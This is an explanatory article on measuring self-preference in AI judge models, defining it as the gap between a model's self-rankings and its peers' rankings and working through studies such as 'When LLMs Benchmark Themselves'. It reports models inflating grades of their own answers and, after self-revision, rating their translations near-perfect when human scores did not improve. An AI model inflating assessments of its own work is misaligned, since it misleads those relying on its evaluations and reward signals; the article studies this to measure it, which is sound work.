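# Measuring self-preference in AI judges as the gap between self-rankings and peer rankings

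## Model judges, self-preference and the bias of an estimator

A model judge, or evaluator model, is a large language model (LLM) that scores or ranks the answers of AI models. Researchers use judges to run benchmarks, supply reward signals in training and let a model revise its own drafts. A judge often evaluates its own answers alongside those of other models, and it may rate its own higher than their quality warrants. Researchers call this self-preference, though some call it self-bias or self-enhancement bias. One way to measure it uses the statistical concept of the bias of an estimator. The researcher treats a model's ranking of itself as an estimate, uses the average ranking from other models in place of the true value, and takes the difference as the bias.

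### Scores, ranks and the judge matrix

Human graders are slow and expensive, and many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer key that a program could check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, examined strong LLMs as substitutes for human graders. In their tests, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The judge receives a prompt with the question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and returns its verdict as text.

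A judge can score each answer, say from 0 to 10, or rank the answers in order. Only scores can show that every answer was poor, since a ranking always puts one first. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematics, uses scores because a student needs to know how good the solution is, which a comparison with someone else's solution wouldn't show. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

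The simplest ranking is a choice between two answers. It gives the judge something to compare each answer against, but the number of pairs grows quickly (eight answers make 28). Many researchers also run each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges tend to favour an answer based on whether it comes first or second. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes the alternative, listwise judging, in which the judge sees all the answers at once.

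Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected both scores and ranks in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, presented in random order and without names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked the answers from 1 to 8 with no ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores, and a judge that gave two answers identical marks still had to place one above the other.

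The judge matrix is a table of several judges' verdicts, with one row per model judged and one column per judge. In this invented example, three models answered the same questions, and each then scored all three models' answers from 0 to 10.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by model A | **8** | 9 | 7 |
| Answers by model B | 6 | **7** | 6 |
| Answers by model C | 4 | 2 | **5** |

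The diagonal holds the self-scores, which are 8, 7 and 5. Every other cell holds a score from a peer, meaning another model in the study that also acts as a judge. Each column shows one judge's scores for all the models' answers. Each row shows all the judges' scores for one model's answers, which is the more useful comparison. Model A ranks itself first in its column, but its 8 is midway between the 9 and the 7 that its peers gave the same answers, so its row doesn't suggest inflation. Model C ranks itself last, yet it gives its own answers a 5 where its peers give them a 4 and a 2. A model's rank in its own column therefore doesn't show whether it overrates itself.

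When the scores in the same table are converted to ranks, all three judges put A first, B second and C third, so the ranks don't show that C scores itself generously.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text. In its main runs, each model graded its own conversations, which the paper calls convenient but also a conflict of interest. To measure how much this distorted the grades, the researchers had all eleven models grade every conversation again, which gave a matrix of 121 cells.

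### Why a high self-score proves little

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers better than their quality warrants. It is difficult to measure because this requires some estimate of how good the answers really were. The definition applies whatever the cause. A model may favour its own text because it recognises it, or because it favours a style that happens to be its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also found that judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

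Take two models, A and B, with A as the judge. A gives its own answers an 8 and B's answers a 6. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write a judge's score as the sum of two parts, the true quality of the answer and the judge's bias towards it. If A has no bias either way towards B's answers, then

$$8 - 6 = (Q_A - Q_B) + b_A,$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the true qualities of the two sets of answers and $b_A$ is A's bias towards its own. That is one equation with two unknowns. If A's answers really are two points better, the bias is zero. If the two models write equally well, the bias is 2. And if A's answers are three points better, then A underrates itself by a point, even though it still puts itself well ahead. More questions would fix the difference of 2 more exactly, but they would not divide it into its parts.

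Choices between pairs have the same problem. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, the probability that A picks its own answer is $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$, where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality, $b_A$ is A's bias toward its own answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A model picks itself 73% of the time if it has a quality advantage of 1 and no bias, or no advantage and a bias of 1 (own arithmetic). Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may be right to prefer itself every time if it beats a much weaker rival on every question.

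Early work still reported the effect in this form. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured how strongly models preferred their own news summaries to those written by other models and by people. They acknowledged that this preference "can be justifiable" when the model's own summary is better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, while Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. They drew no conclusion about self-preference because their data were limited and the differences were small.

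The confusion matters because strong models often do write the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems with known solutions and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer in such a case, it was right about 97% of the time. A raw tally of how often the judge votes for itself would count all of those choices as self-preference. The model was also biased, since it still chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong. The 97% figure is high despite this bias because the model was seldom wrong.

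In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a benchmark in which models play attackers in a simulated world, the model Doubao-1.6 judged its own runs less favourably than the other three judges did on average. It scored its runs as an attacker 3.3 percentage points above the average of the scores it gave, which would look like favouritism without the peer scores. The other judges placed the same runs 4.9, 3.1 and 4.2 points above their own averages, averaging 4.1 points, or 0.8 more than Doubao gave itself.

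### Bias and variance

Statistics has a precise vocabulary for measurements that go wrong in one direction. Somebody wants to know a quantity $\theta$, the estimand. An estimator is a procedure that turns data into a guess at that quantity, and the guess it produces on one occasion, $\hat\theta$, is an estimate. Repeated on fresh data, the procedure gives somewhat different estimates, and their long-run average is the expected value, $E[\hat\theta]$. Two different things can then be wrong with the procedure:

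$$\text{Bias} = E[\hat\theta] - \theta, \qquad \text{Variance} = E\big[(\hat\theta - E[\hat\theta])^2\big].$$

An estimator's bias is the difference between its long-run average and the true value. Its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average, whether or not the average is correct. The mean squared error combines both: it is the variance plus the square of the bias.

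Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high. When a 70 kg person uses it repeatedly, the readings (71.6, 72.5, 71.9 and so on) scatter around 72 with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. A single reading has a mean squared error of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. The average of 25 readings scatters only a fifth as much, so its mean squared error is 2² + 0.1² = 4.01. Averaging removes most of the scatter but leaves the 2 kg bias unchanged.

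The readings themselves cannot reveal this. Twenty-five values around 72 look just the same as those of an accurate scale under a person who weighs 72 kg. To find the fault, somebody has to bring in a weight of known mass, or a better scale, or at least another scale. (If the second scale comes from the same faulty batch, the two will agree and the fault will stay hidden.)

These terms carry over easily to model judges. The estimand is the quality of a model's answers, the estimator is the procedure of asking that model to grade them, and each self-score is an estimate. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly applies the terms this way, with human ratings as the ideal source of the true value. Self-preference is then the bias of a model's grading of itself. A single inflated score is not evidence of that bias, because it can come from scatter alone.

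Variance is easier to deal with than bias. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, compared seven models as the engine of a university chatbot, and the judge, GPT-5.4, was one of the seven. They ran the judge at temperature 0, which reduces variance by making a model's output as repeatable as possible. They also checked the ranking with judges from other companies, and only this second step can provide evidence about bias.

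Ansari and colleagues found that a judge placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions nearer to first place than the other judges placed the same answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. With 620 questions, the random error is small and a model clearly disagrees with its peers, but the narrow interval doesn't show that the peers were right.

### Something must stand in for the true value

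A person has a weight whether or not anybody knows it. *Measurement Process Characterization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines bias as the difference between the average of measurements on an object and its true value, and notes that for a working laboratory this difference is "generally unknown". In practice, the laboratory compares its results with those of a reference laboratory or, for some units of measurement, with a consensus among several laboratories. The standards body ASTM replaces the true value in its definition of bias with "an accepted reference value", which can be a consensus.

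Open-ended answers pose an earlier problem, because people do not agree on what the true value would be. In the chatbot study, Farinas and colleagues had three people grade 43 answers for correctness as 0, 1 or 2. Although every question came with a written correct answer, the three gave the same grade to just 55.8% of the answers. One was stricter, with an average grade of 1.14 against 1.28 and 1.30 for the other two. They were unanimous on 89.7% of the items when judging a narrower question, whether the chatbot's source documents supported the answer. The questions were about university exam rules, a fairly dry subject, so we should not expect closer agreement on which of two essays or two pieces of advice is better.

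Every figure for self-preference therefore depends on a reference, which stands in for the true quality of the answers. The reference can be human scores, checkable answers, an independent metric or the average verdict of the model's peers. With any of these, a positive figure means that the model favours itself, and a negative one that it underrates itself. For scores, the figure is the self-score minus the reference. For ranks, it is the reference minus the self-rank, since first place has the lowest number.

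The same verdicts can show that a judge favours or underrates itself, depending on the reference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured how often Qwen's answers won. Qwen's win rate was 52.3% when Qwen judged, 50.0% when Llama judged, and 54.5% when a panel of three outside models judged. Qwen therefore favours itself by 2.3 percentage points relative to Llama's verdicts but underrates itself by 2.2 points relative to the panel's (own arithmetic). Llama's verdicts may also be biased, since it was judging its own answers against Qwen's.

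## The definition: from human scores to peer rankings

In 2024, Xu and colleagues defined the bias of a model's self-assessment by comparing that assessment with human scores, or with an estimate of them. A year later, a paper with the same first author replaced the human score with the average ranking from other models. The formula barely changed, but it now compares a model's self-ranking with its peers' rankings, which can also be wrong.

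### Predicted quality minus true quality

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why models sometimes fail to improve their own work. They studied self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, lists its errors, rewrites it to fix them, and then repeats the last two steps. A model that overlooks its own errors has little to fix. The researchers therefore measured how far each model's assessment of its own drafts was from their true quality. For $n$ drafts,

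$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat q_i - q_i\right),$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the quality that the model assigns to draft $i$ and $q_i$ is the draft's true quality. A positive result means that the model overrates its drafts on average.

Much of the work was on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The model marked each error in its translation as minor, major or critical, and the errors became deductions on a scale from 0 (no errors) to −25. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 translated a sentence about diabetic mice and then revised it twice. A separate feedback model scored the three versions −10, −6 and −1, while the human scores were −11, −2 and −1. Subtracting the human scores from the feedback model's scores gives 1, −4 and 0, an average of −1 (own arithmetic), so the feedback model was slightly too harsh on average.

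Human scores are expensive, so for most of the experiments the researchers took $q_i$ from BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings by comparing a translation with a reference translation. BLEURT's scores run from roughly 0 to 1, so the researchers converted them to the human scale. They took 28,125 translations that had both kinds of score and matched the two sets by percentile. For example, a BLEURT score at the 30th percentile becomes the human score at the 30th percentile. This conversion doesn't correct BLEURT's mistakes. If BLEURT underrates translations from Yoruba, every model that translates Yoruba will seem to overrate itself more than it does.

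The researchers also ran a small check with human scores on the Yoruba translations:

| Model and stage | Human score | Self-score | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first draft | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4, after ten rounds | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5, first draft | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 | 0.803 |
| GPT-3.5, after ten rounds | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 | 0.885 |
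| Gemini, first draft | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 | 0.355 |
| Gemini, after ten rounds | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 | 0.766 |

(Gemini's first bias figure doesn't match the two averages beside it, which differ by 8.38.)

After ten rounds of revision, GPT-4 rated its translations as nearly perfect, while the human score had not improved. One annotator did all the human evaluation for the paper, in six hours. If that annotator was unusually strict, every bias figure in the table would be too high, but strictness would not explain why the bias grew, since the same person scored the translations before and after revision.

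### Distance skewness

The last column of the table holds a second statistic. The bias is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model's errors on four drafts are 3, −1, −1 and −1. The bias is zero, yet the model badly overrates one draft and slightly underrates the other three. Distance skewness measures how far the errors are from being symmetric around zero. If $x_i$ is the error on draft $i$, then

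$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x_i - x_k\right|, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x_i + x_k\right|.$$

The numerator, $D$, adds up the distances between each pair of errors. The denominator, $S$, does the same after flipping the sign of one error in each pair. If the errors are symmetric around zero, flipping signs doesn't change the total, so the fraction is 1 and the skewness is 0. If the model makes the same error every time, the numerator is 0 and the skewness is 1. For the four errors above, the sums are 24 and 36, so the skewness is 1 − 24/36 = 1/3 (own arithmetic).

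The statistic can't be negative because of an inequality that Székely and Móri proved in 2001. If two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected absolute value of their sum is at least as large as that of their difference. *On the Szekely-Mori Asymmetry Criterion Statistics for Binary Vectors with Independent Components* (Menshenin and Zubkov, 2008) restates this inequality.

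Distance skewness doesn't show how large the errors are. A judge that adds 0.1 points to every draft has a skewness of 1, and so does a judge that adds 10. The two statistics are therefore more useful together. In the human check, both rose for all three models, so the errors became larger on average and more one-sided.

### What the 2024 measure found

Xu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2, Mixtral and DeepSeek. Besides translating, the models solved mathematics problems and wrote sentences containing a given list of words. All six showed self-bias, which generally grew as they revised their work. The bias was not always present at the start. Gemini, for example, first scored its translations from Javanese lower than BLEURT did, and only later overrated them. In the Yoruba experiments, revision made the translations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini more fluent and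 easier to understand, but no more accurate.

Newer models have also gained little from unaided revision. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most models' answers were not substantially better after five rounds than at first. The models improved much more when told what was missing, which suggests that they have more trouble finding faults than fixing them.

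The 2024 definition doesn't compare how a judge rates its own work with how it rates the work of others, so a judge that is too generous to everyone also has a positive bias. In one of the paper's experiments, however, GPT-4 and Gemini were not simply generous to every translation. They underrated 100 translations from Yoruba produced by a separate translation system, Madlad400-10b. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased these translations, the bias of all three rose. The paraphrases were mostly worse than the originals, but the models scored them as improvements.

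Another experiment copied a training method in which a model writes several answers, scores them itself and learns from the best. When LLaMA2-7B wrote one translation of each text, its bias was 8.75 points. When it wrote 32 and picked the one it scored highest, the bias of the chosen translations was 20.9. For Mixtral the bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5, and for DeepSeek from 14.8 to 18.5. Some of this rise could come from random error in the scores rather than self-preference. The highest of 32 scores will often be too high by chance, so even an unbiased judge would on average overrate the answers it picks. This selection effect doesn't apply to the single-translation figures, which are already large.

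External feedback reduced the bias. When a model that could see a reference translation pointed out the errors, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all steadily improved their translations. Model size also helped. The largest LLaMA2 model's bias levelled off after five rounds, while the bias of the two smaller ones kept growing.

### Replacing the true value with a peer average

The 2024 definition requires a true score for every answer, which many tasks lack. Wenda Xu, the first author of *Pride and Prejudice*, and other colleagues addressed this problem in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, first posted in September 2025. They studied benchmarks in which a model both writes the test and grades the answers. Such benchmarks are most attractive for languages with few human-written tests, where reference translations and human ratings are also scarce. The researchers therefore used the models' judgments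 of each other as the reference.

They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts to translate. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored each translation from 1 to 6. For each text, the researchers converted these scores into ranks, with rank 1 for the highest score. Each cell of the judge matrix is one model's average rank over all the texts from one judge. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, the judges gave ranks directly.

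Ranks make different judges easier to compare, as the paper's results for Chinese-to-English translation show. Claude gave its own translations an average score of 5.633, higher than it gave either rival, while Gemini and GPT gave Claude's translations 5.998 and 5.986. Compared with the average of those two scores, Claude seems to underrate itself by 0.36 points (own arithmetic), even though it ranked itself first. Claude gave everyone lower scores on its test, either because it was a stricter judge or because its texts were harder to translate. Converting scores to ranks removes such differences in level, but it also discards information and requires a rule for ties.

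With $n$ models, the definition is

$$\text{Bias}_i = R_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the average rank that judge $j$ gives to model $i$. The first term, $R_{ii}$, is the model's self-rank, which takes the place of the predicted quality in the 2024 formula. The sum adds up the ranks that model $i$ gets from every other judge. Dividing by $n-1$, the number of those judges, gives the peer average, which takes the place of the true quality.

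This formula gives a negative figure for a model that favours itself. Reversing the subtraction makes that figure positive:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij} - R_{ii}.$$

This is the self-peer gap, which Ansari and colleagues use in this direction and call Answer Rank Bias. They compute it separately for each question, after correcting each rank for the order in which the judge saw the answers. They then average the gaps within each question and calculate the confidence interval from the variation between questions. The eight models' gaps on one question are not independent, because each judge's ranks also count toward the other seven models' peer averages.

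The same subtraction works with scores. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, subtracts the average peer score from the self-score. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave itself 0.882 and got 0.786 from its peers, a gap of 0.096. The general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini gave itself 0.907 and got 0.856 from its peers, a gap of 0.051. The study calls HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's bias severe and GPT-4o-mini's moderate.

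### A worked example

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* includes a full table of average ranks for translation from Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia, into English.

| | Gemini as judge | GPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations by Gemini | **1.00** | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| Translations by GPT | 1.21 | **1.18** | 1.54 |
| Translations by Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | **1.17** |

To find Gemini's gap, we average the two ranks it got from its peers, 1.52 and 1.70, which gives 1.61. We then subtract its self-rank of 1.00, which leaves 0.61. The other two gaps work the same way:

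| Model | Peer average | Self-rank | Self-peer gap | Published figure, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.591 |
| GPT | 1.375 | 1.18 | 0.195 | 0.202 |
| Claude | 1.785 | 1.17 | 0.615 | 0.617 |

All three models rank themselves better than their peers rank them. The calculated gaps are close to the published ones, although Gemini's differs by slightly more than rounding can explain.

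GPT's gap comes almost entirely from one peer. Gemini ranks GPT's translations at 1.21, nearly the same as GPT's own 1.18, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Claude ranks them at 1.54. With only two peers, each judge makes up half of the reference, so the data can't show whether GPT slightly overrates itself or Claude underrates GPT.

The paper supports its finding by comparing the ranks within each column. In every column, the confidence interval of the self-rank lies entirely below those of the other two ranks, so every judge clearly puts itself first. One judge might really be the best translator, but all three can't be, so at least two must be wrong.

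This argument is incomplete because each judge graded translations of texts it had written itself, so the three judges were not grading the same translations. Each model could be the best at translating its own texts, and then all three judges would be right. The self-peer gaps in this table therefore combine biased grading with any real advantage a model has on its own texts.

### The gap is a difference between two errors

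Suppose we can check the bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high only against a second scale that reads 0.5 kg too high. Their readings differ by 1.5 kg, so anyone who treats the second scale as correct will underestimate the first scale's error.

The self-peer gap has the same structure. Let $\theta_i$ be the true average rank of model $i$'s answers, and let $f_{ij}$ be the number of places by which judge $j$ ranks them too high. A favourable error lowers the rank number, so

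$$R_{ij} = \theta_i - f_{ij}.$$

If we put this into the formula for the gap, we get

$$G_i = \left(\theta_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}\right) - \left(\theta_i - f_{ii}\right) = f_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}.$$

The self-peer gap is a judge's error in ranking itself minus its peers' average error in ranking it. The same holds for scores if $f_{ij}$ is the number of points by which a judge scores a model too high.

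The true quality $\theta_i$ has dropped out, which is the main advantage of the method. Every judge assesses the same answers, so a strong model isn't counted as self-preferring just because it writes well. A weak model can have a large gap even if it ranks itself near the bottom.

However, the judge's error about itself and the average error of its peers are both still unknown. The gap equals the estimator bias, $f_{ii}$, only if the average peer error is zero. Individual peers can be wrong, as long as the errors of those that are too harsh cancel out the errors of those that are too generous. Otherwise, the gap differs from $f_{ii}$ by the size of the average peer error.

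Gemini's gap of 0.61 in the Bemba table is consistent with very different biases, depending on its true average rank. For simplicity, this table ignores that the judges graded different texts.

| Gemini's true average rank | Peers' average error about Gemini | Gemini's error about itself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.61 too harsh | none | 0.61 |
| 1.31 | 0.30 too harsh | 0.31 too generous | 0.61 |
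| 1.61 | none | 0.61 too generous | 0.61 |
| 1.90 | 0.29 too generous | 0.90 too generous | 0.61 |

In the first row, Gemini judges itself without error and its peers cause the whole gap. In the last row, Gemini's bias is 1.5 times the gap. We cannot determine from the judge matrix which row is correct.

A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because the errors cancel if a model and its peers all overrate its answers by the same amount. Judges can be too generous to other models. In *CLExEval*, GPT-4o-mini gave passing scores to nearly half of the answers that the study classed as consensus failures. The 2024 definition would still count a model's generosity to its own answers, because it uses an outside reference.

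Xu's second team recognises this limit and describes what it measures as relative self-preference. A self-peer gap shows how much more highly a model rates itself than its peers rate it. We need some further reason to trust the peers before we can say that the model overrates itself.

### What changes when the reference is a rank

Unlike the person's weight in the bathroom scale example, a model's rank depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose a model gives its own answers an 8 and its peers give them a 7.5. If three rivals get 7.6, 7.7 and 7.8 from every judge, the model ranks itself first and its peers rank it fourth, so the gap is three places. If the rivals instead get 4, 5 and 6, everyone ranks the model first and the gap is zero, even though the model and its peers still disagree by half a point about its answers.

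A related problem arises when researchers compare algorithms. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) examines a common test that compares two algorithms by their average ranks across many datasets. Whether the test finds a significant difference between the two can depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. The paper recommends tests that use only those two algorithms' results. A self-peer gap in ranks can't be fixed as simply, because each rank depends on the whole set of models. Gaps from studies with different models or numbers of models are therefore hard to compare.

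Strict rankings also let us calculate the average bias of a group of models that all judge themselves, even if we know nothing about the quality of any answer. When a judge ranks eight answers from 1 to 8 with no ties, the ranks average 4.5, and so do the true ranks. The group's average bias is therefore the difference between 4.5 and the average self-rank. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the average gap of 1.22 places between self-rank and peer rank implies an average self-rank of about 3.43, so the eight models placed their own answers about 1.07 places too high on average (own arithmetic, leaving aside the correction for presentation order).

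The average gap is larger than the average bias because a judge that moves itself up must move others down. Each model's peers also favour themselves, so they rank the model slightly too low, here by about 0.15 places on average. In a strict ranking, the average gap is $n/(n-1)$ times the average bias, which makes it 14% larger with eight models and 50% larger with three.

This calculation works for the group as a whole, but it can't show how much any one model overrates itself, because the errors about a particular model don't have to cancel. It also fails for the Bemba table, where ties are common. Without ties, the ranks from 1 to 3 in each column would add up to 6, but the columns add up to 3.85, 4.63 and 4.41.

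More data doesn't remove bias in the peer rankings either. With 800 Bemba texts from each model instead of 200, the confidence intervals would be about half as wide, but if peers rank Gemini too low by an average of 0.3 places, that error would remain.

### Why every row sums to zero

The same formula can be applied to the rest of the table. For any judge and any model, we can take the average rank from the other judges and subtract the rank from this one. A positive result means that the judge ranks the model more favourably than the other judges do. For the Bemba table, this gives the following figures (own arithmetic):

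| | Gemini as judge | GPT as judge | Claude as judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations by Gemini | **0.61** | −0.17 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Translations by GPT | 0.15 | **0.195** | −0.345 | 0 |
| Translations by Claude | −0.09 | −0.525 | **0.615** | 0 |

It is tempting to read the negative cells as hostility to rivals. GPT, for instance, seems to favour itself a little and to mark Claude down heavily. But every row has to sum to zero, whatever the judges do. If $\bar R_i$ is the average of all the ranks in row $i$, including the self-rank, then the figure for judge $j$ is

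$$\frac{n\bar R_i - R_{ij}}{n-1} - R_{ij} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\bar R_i - R_{ij}\right).$$

Each cell is therefore the difference between one judge's rank and the average of its row, multiplied by a constant. These differences add up to zero across the row, so if the diagonal cell is positive, the other cells must be negative on average. With three models, a self-peer gap of 0.61 means the other two cells must average −0.305, even if both of those judges are completely accurate.

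The negative cells thus restate the positive cell on the diagonal and are not separate evidence that models mark down their rivals. The differences between them do carry some information. In Gemini's row, Claude's −0.44 is lower than GPT's −0.17 because Claude ranked Gemini's translations lower than GPT did, but the table can't show which of the two was more accurate.

The same restriction applies to models that don't act as judges. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, the three judges also ranked three open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3 an average rank of 2.558, about a quarter of a place worse than the other two judges gave it. With the sign reversed, the published figures for Qwen3 are −0.25, 0.09 and 0.16, which again add up to zero. The two positive figures could mean that Gemini and Claude favour Qwen3, but they would be the same if both judges were accurate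 and only GPT had ranked it too low.

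## What the measure found when models wrote and graded their own tests

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* tries to separate biased grading from a model's real advantage on its own texts by also testing the models in one role at a time.

### Writing, grading or both

The researchers studied translation into and out of English, mostly for languages in which AI models have little training text, such as Bemba, Kurdish and Aymara (a language of Bolivia and Peru). Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction. To vary the texts, the researchers randomly chose a topic, subtopic, length and one of 18 styles for each prompt.

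A model acting as grader saw one text and one translation at a time, and explained its assessment before giving a score. The top score of 6 meant a perfectly accurate and natural translation. The experiment had three conditions:

| Model's role | Who writes the texts | Who grades the translations | What the peer average is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and grading | Each model | The model that wrote the text | The model's average rank on its peers' tests, graded by those peers |
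| Writing only | Each model | MetricX-QE | The model's average rank on its peers' tests, graded by MetricX-QE |
| Grading only | People | Each model | The model's average rank on a shared test, graded by its peers |

MetricX-QE is a Google neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation, without needing a reference translation. When it does the grading, the other two models are peers only in that they supply tests. The human-written texts in the grading-only condition come from FLORES-200, a standard collection for testing translation.

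The earlier formula for the gap can be extended to cover all three conditions. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the true average rank of model $i$ on test $j$, and let $f_{ij}$ be, as before, the grader's error in the model's favour. The gap is then

$$G_i = \left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{ij} - \theta_{ii}\right) + \left(f_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}\right).$$

The first bracket is the model's home advantage, or how much better it really ranks on its own texts than on its peers' texts. The second is the difference in grading errors. When all the judges grade the same human-written texts, the home advantage is zero and only the difference in grading errors remains.

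In the writing-only condition, the errors in the second bracket come from MetricX-QE. If the metric always ranks Gemini's translations half a place too high, that error is the same on every test and cancels out. An error affects the gap only if it changes from test to test, for example because the metric is less accurate on one model's texts.

No model judges itself in the writing-only condition, so a positive gap there isn't self-preference. It still means the test is biased, because the model that wrote the test looks better on it than on other tests.

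### Do the two sources of bias compound?

These are the self-peer gaps for translation into English, averaged over the languages. The gaps are measured in ranking places, and each ranking has three, so no gap can be larger than 2.

| Role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Grading only | 0.302 | 0.443 | 0.303 |
| Sum of these two (own arithmetic) | 0.426 | 0.682 | 0.396 |
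| Writing and grading | 0.261 | 0.294 | 0.550 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.174 for Gemini's writing-only gap.)

Every gap was positive. When the models both wrote and graded the tests, each came first on its own benchmark on average, although Gemini did not in Kurdish. Anyone relying on a single model's benchmark would therefore have picked a different winner depending on which model wrote it.

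The researchers conclude that the two sources of bias compound. In support of this, all three models had larger gaps when they both wrote and graded the tests than when they only wrote them. But Gemini and GPT had even larger gaps when they only graded. Only Claude's combined gap was larger than the sum of its two separate gaps, while GPT's was less than half the sum. Averaged over the three models, the gap was 0.37 with both roles and 0.35 with grading alone (own arithmetic).

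The researchers report the grading-only results separately because they say the different texts rule out a direct comparison. This caution is reasonable. For instance, tied translations share the better rank, so the gaps on the model-written texts would shrink if judges gave more tied scores there. The gaps also vary widely between languages. When Gemini both wrote and graded the tests, its gap was 0.591 for Bemba and 0.157 for Aymara, so the difference of 0.041 between its combined and grading-only averages means little.

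It is sounder to compare models that both write and grade the test with models that only write it, because the texts stay the same and only the grader changes. Replacing MetricX-QE with the models' own grading added 0.137 places to Gemini's gap, 0.055 to GPT's and 0.457 to Claude's (own arithmetic). This suggests that self-grading adds to the advantage from writing the test, but not that the two effects strengthen each other. Testing that would require all three models to grade the translations of all three models' texts.

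### Tests with an answer key

In these translation tests, the model writing the test supplies only a text to translate. In many other benchmarks it also supplies the correct answers, so its mistakes can end up in the answer key. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied such tests in mathematics and language understanding, using human-made benchmarks as the reference instead of peers.

A model's bias is its relative accuracy on its own test minus its relative accuracy on the human-made benchmark. Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which allows for differences in difficulty between the tests. The average bias of the seven models was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A bias of 0.103 means that a model with average accuracy on the human-made benchmark would score about 10% above average on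 its own test.

The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. In mathematics, rephrasing human-written questions in a model's own words gave it an advantage of 0.021. When the model wrote the questions but another model, o3-mini, rephrased and answered them, the advantage was 0.025. When the model supplied only the answers to human-written questions, the advantage was 0.092. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key often repeats it when taking the test, and the mistake is then graded as correct.

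By this measure, wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while style accounted for 15% and 9%. These percentages are shares of the three parts' sum, which in mathematics is 0.137 (own arithmetic), more than the 0.103 for the whole test. As with Gemini and GPT in the translation study, the separately measured effects don't add up to the combined effect.

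A translation test without an answer key can't contain this kind of error, so any real advantage for the model that wrote the test must come from the text itself, such as its style, subject or wording.

Using questions written by several models reduces bias, because each model's own questions then make up a smaller share of the test. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues first corrected individual questions and answers, which lowered the average bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the corrected questions from several models lowered it to 0.022.

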